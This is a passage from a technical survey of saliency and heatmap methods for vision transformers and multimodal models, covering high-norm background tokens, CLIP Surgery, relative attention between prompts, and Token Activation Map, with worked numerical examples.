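This explains how the spots form in a trained network, but not why training produces them. Darcet and colleagues saw them only in the three largest sizes of DINOv2. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) reproduced most of the original findings but found high-norm tokens in smaller networks too. A small OpenCLIP network was affected more than a large one. In the attention maps of DINOv2-L, they also found bright spots at tokens without high norms, so a filter based on the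 norm would miss some spots. They call the cause an open question.

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) propose in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* that the easiest way for a network to reduce its training error is to spread information about the object over many background patches, which they call lazy aggregation. This is easiest because image labels don't specify where the object is, most patches are background, and attention lets any patch absorb information from any other. On this account, high norms are a late symptom of lazy aggregation.

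One study measured how closely each patch's token resembles the summary of the whole image. The most similar patch lay inside the object's box in 68.4% of photographs with a ResNet, but in only 42.7% with a vision transformer. Adding registers removed the transformer's high norms, but the figure was still only 41.5%. Masking more than half of the patches, starting with the most similar, didn't reduce accuracy, while masking the least similar ones reduced it sharply. The model therefore didn't need most of the pixels under the most similar patches, which is evidence against it using them as context.

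Shi and colleagues also trained networks in which each patch could exchange information only with nearby patches. Restricting every layer this way raised the share of hits from 50.1% to 59.8% but lowered classification accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%. Larger patches, which reduce the proportion of background tokens, had a similar effect. These experiments support the claim that long-range attention moves information onto the background. They are weaker evidence that this happens because it makes a low training error easier to reach, since both changes also made the networks worse classifiers.

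Subtracting the heatmap for a rival class may not remove such a spot. Suppose a patch on a duck scores 2 for "duck" and 1.5 for "gull", and a token on the sky points in the same direction but is ten times as long. The sky token then scores 20 and 15. The differences are 0.5 for the duck and 5 for the sky, so the sky is still ten times as bright. The spot would cancel only if the token contained nothing that distinguished the two classes, and the aircraft experiment suggests that these tokens contain a great deal.

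### CLIP Surgery and the response common to many labels

CLIP, the model that OpenCLIP reproduces, has one network for images and another for text. They are trained so that a photograph and its caption get similar lists of numbers. A simple heatmap for "dog" shows how similar each patch's token is to the text "dog". *Exploring Visual Interpretability for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2022) reported that these heatmaps tend to be brighter on the background than on the object, and attributed this to the step that pools the patches into one summary.

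*A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured background leakage in five versions of CLIP on four image collections. The researchers rescaled each heatmap and subtracted the average score outside the object from the average score on it. The difference was negative in all 20 cases, meaning the background scored higher than the object on average. It ranged from −9.9 to −27.9 points on a scale from −100 to 100.

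An earlier remedy, RCLIP, reverses the heatmap so that dark areas become bright. For a ResNet-50 version of CLIP on VOC 2012, this changed the contrast from −27.9 to +27.9 and raised the overlap with the object from 17.8% to 41.2%. Location measures can therefore improve even when the new heatmap adds no information about what the model computed.

CLIP Surgery, a method by Li, Wang and colleagues, has two parts, the first of which changes the attention. The network normally decides how much information tokens exchange by comparing two different transformations of them, and the researchers found that this often links an object to unrelated background. CLIP Surgery adds a parallel path, starting at the seventh layer, in which each token draws mainly on tokens with similar content. This path leaves out the network's other processing steps.

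The second part is a subtraction. Li, Wang and colleagues noticed that an empty text produces a heatmap with much the same bright spots as real labels do, so the spots can't depend on the meaning of the label. They therefore subtract the response that many labels have in common. Their formula works on separate features, but after adding these up it becomes

$$D^c_p = M^c_p - \sum_k \pi^k M^k_p,$$

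where $M^k_p$ is the similarity between patch $p$ and label $k$, and $\pi^k$ is the label's softmax weight for the whole image. Apart from the factor $1-\pi^c$, which is the same at every patch, this is Wang and Wang's weighted contrast, so a response that all labels share cancels completely.

In practice, CLIP Surgery comes close to subtracting a plain average, because it multiplies the similarities by only 2 before applying softmax. Labels with similarities of 0.3 and 0.2 therefore get weights that differ by a factor of just 1.22. Subtracting the average does almost nothing in an ordinary classifier, whose class weights sum to about zero. But CLIP compares patches with text, so the lists for different labels need not cancel this way, and the empty-text heatmaps suggest that they don't.

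With a single text and no other labels to average, CLIP Surgery subtracts the heatmap of the empty text.

An ablation on PASCAL Context, a collection with outlines for both objects and scenery, separates the two parts for one vision transformer.

| Version | Contrast between object and background | Mean intersection over union |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | −16.7 | 15.8% |
| New attention path | 31.2 | 43.5% |
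| New attention path and subtraction | 34.3 | 46.3% |

The subtraction accounts for 2.8 of the 30.5 points gained in overlap and 3.2 of the 51.1 points gained in contrast. The table doesn't include the subtraction without the new path, so the subtraction could have a larger effect on the original heatmaps. Even so, the background highlighting in these tests seems to come mainly from where the network's attention puts information, and correcting the attention removed most of it.

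The new path also changes what the heatmap explains. CLIP's decision still comes from the original attention, so a clean heatmap from the parallel path may hide a real dependence on the background. The separate sigmoid branch in *Beyond Softmax* has the same weakness.

### Comparing the question with a generic prompt

Multimodal language models combine an image network of this kind with a language model, which answers questions about a picture one token at a time. Here a token can also be a word or part of a word. Jiang and colleagues found that the high-norm patches drew the language model's attention in one such system, LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, and that moving them outside the image made the attention maps clearer.

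Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, deal with irrelevant attention by comparing two prompts. They record how much the start of the answer draws on each image patch when the model receives the real question $q$, and again when it receives the generic instruction $q'$, "Write a general description of the image." They then divide one attention map by the other at every patch:

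$$A_{\text{rel}} = \frac{A(x,q)}{A(x,q')}.$$

Division can suppress storage patches that subtraction leaves bright. Suppose a patch of sky receives attention of 0.20 with the question and 0.18 with the generic prompt, while a small street sign receives 0.020 and 0.005. Subtraction gives 0.020 for the sky and 0.015 for the sign, so the sky stays brighter. Division gives 1.1 and 4, which brings out the sign. But a patch whose attention rises from 0.0001 to 0.0004 also gets 4, though it barely matters to the answer. The main object may fade too, because a general description is also likely to draw on it.

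To test whether relative attention was highest in the right place, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues used 4,370 questions from TextVQA, a collection of questions about writing in photographs. They divided the total relative attention inside the box around the correct answer by the average total for all boxes of the same size in the image. This ratio was clearly above 1 in most layers of all four models tested (BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL). It was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones, so relative attention was usually concentrated on the right writing even when the model's answer was wrong. Giving BLIP-2 an enlarged crop of the right area raised its accuracy on the smallest writing from 12.1% to 55.8%.

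The ratio shows that the relative attention favours the right area. It doesn't measure how much the division helped, which would require the same ratio for the undivided attention. It also doesn't separate plain background from other objects, because both count as outside the box.

### Removing interference from earlier words

When a model describes a table setting, the heatmap for "fork" may also highlight the plate, because the model has just written "plate". Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, found that heatmaps for related words tend to resemble each other. Their method, TAM, subtracts from each word's heatmap what it shares with the heatmaps of earlier words.

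It starts with a class activation map $A_i$ for word $i$, treating the word as the class. It then averages the heatmaps of the prompt and the earlier words of the answer, giving more weight to those that are more closely related to the current word. If $E_i$ is this average, the corrected heatmap is

$$A_i - s E_i, \qquad s = \frac{\langle A_i, E_i\rangle}{\langle E_i, E_i\rangle},$$

where the brackets again stand for the sum of the products of matching entries. This value of $s$ makes the sum of squared differences as small as possible. CASE uses the same projection on gradients. TAM then applies a filter that smooths out isolated bright or dark patches, and sets negative values to zero.

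Suppose the "fork" heatmap scores 3 on the plate, 4 on the fork and 1 on the tablecloth, while the average of the earlier heatmaps scores 4, 1 and 1. Then $s$ is about 0.94, and the difference is −0.78, 3.06 and 0.06. The plate and the tablecloth almost vanish. If the earlier heatmaps had instead scored 0 on the tablecloth, the difference would be −0.76, 3.06 and 1. The tablecloth would keep its full score, and its share of the positive score would rise from 12.5% to about 25%. The method therefore removes plain background only if the earlier heatmaps highlight it too.

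Subtracting the heatmaps of earlier words can also remove part of the correct highlighting. In the phrase "wooden table", the heatmaps for both words should highlight the table, but TAM treats the one for "wooden" as interference when explaining "table". It makes an exception only for earlier words that exactly repeat the current word.

TAM's main score is the harmonic mean of two measures. The first is the overlap between a noun's heatmap and the outline of the object. The second is how much of the heatmap stays dark for words such as "the" and "and", which correspond to nothing in the picture. This second measure is a useful check for shared responses, because any bright patch for "the" must come from something other than the word's meaning. It isn't enough on its own, because a method can score well by leaving almost everything dark. One older method scored 96.5% this way, with an overlap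 of only 5.7% for nouns.

With Qwen2-VL-2B, TAM improved this score over the best earlier method by 8.96% on COCO captions and by 8.54% on OpenPSG, which also has outlined objects. Across seven models, the gains on COCO captions ranged from 5.45% to 11.0%. These figures include the effect of the smoothing filter as well as the subtraction. Li, Wang and colleagues describe the measures as tests of plausibility. They avoid masking tests of faithfulness because a masked image can lead the model to write a different sentence, with no matching word to compare.
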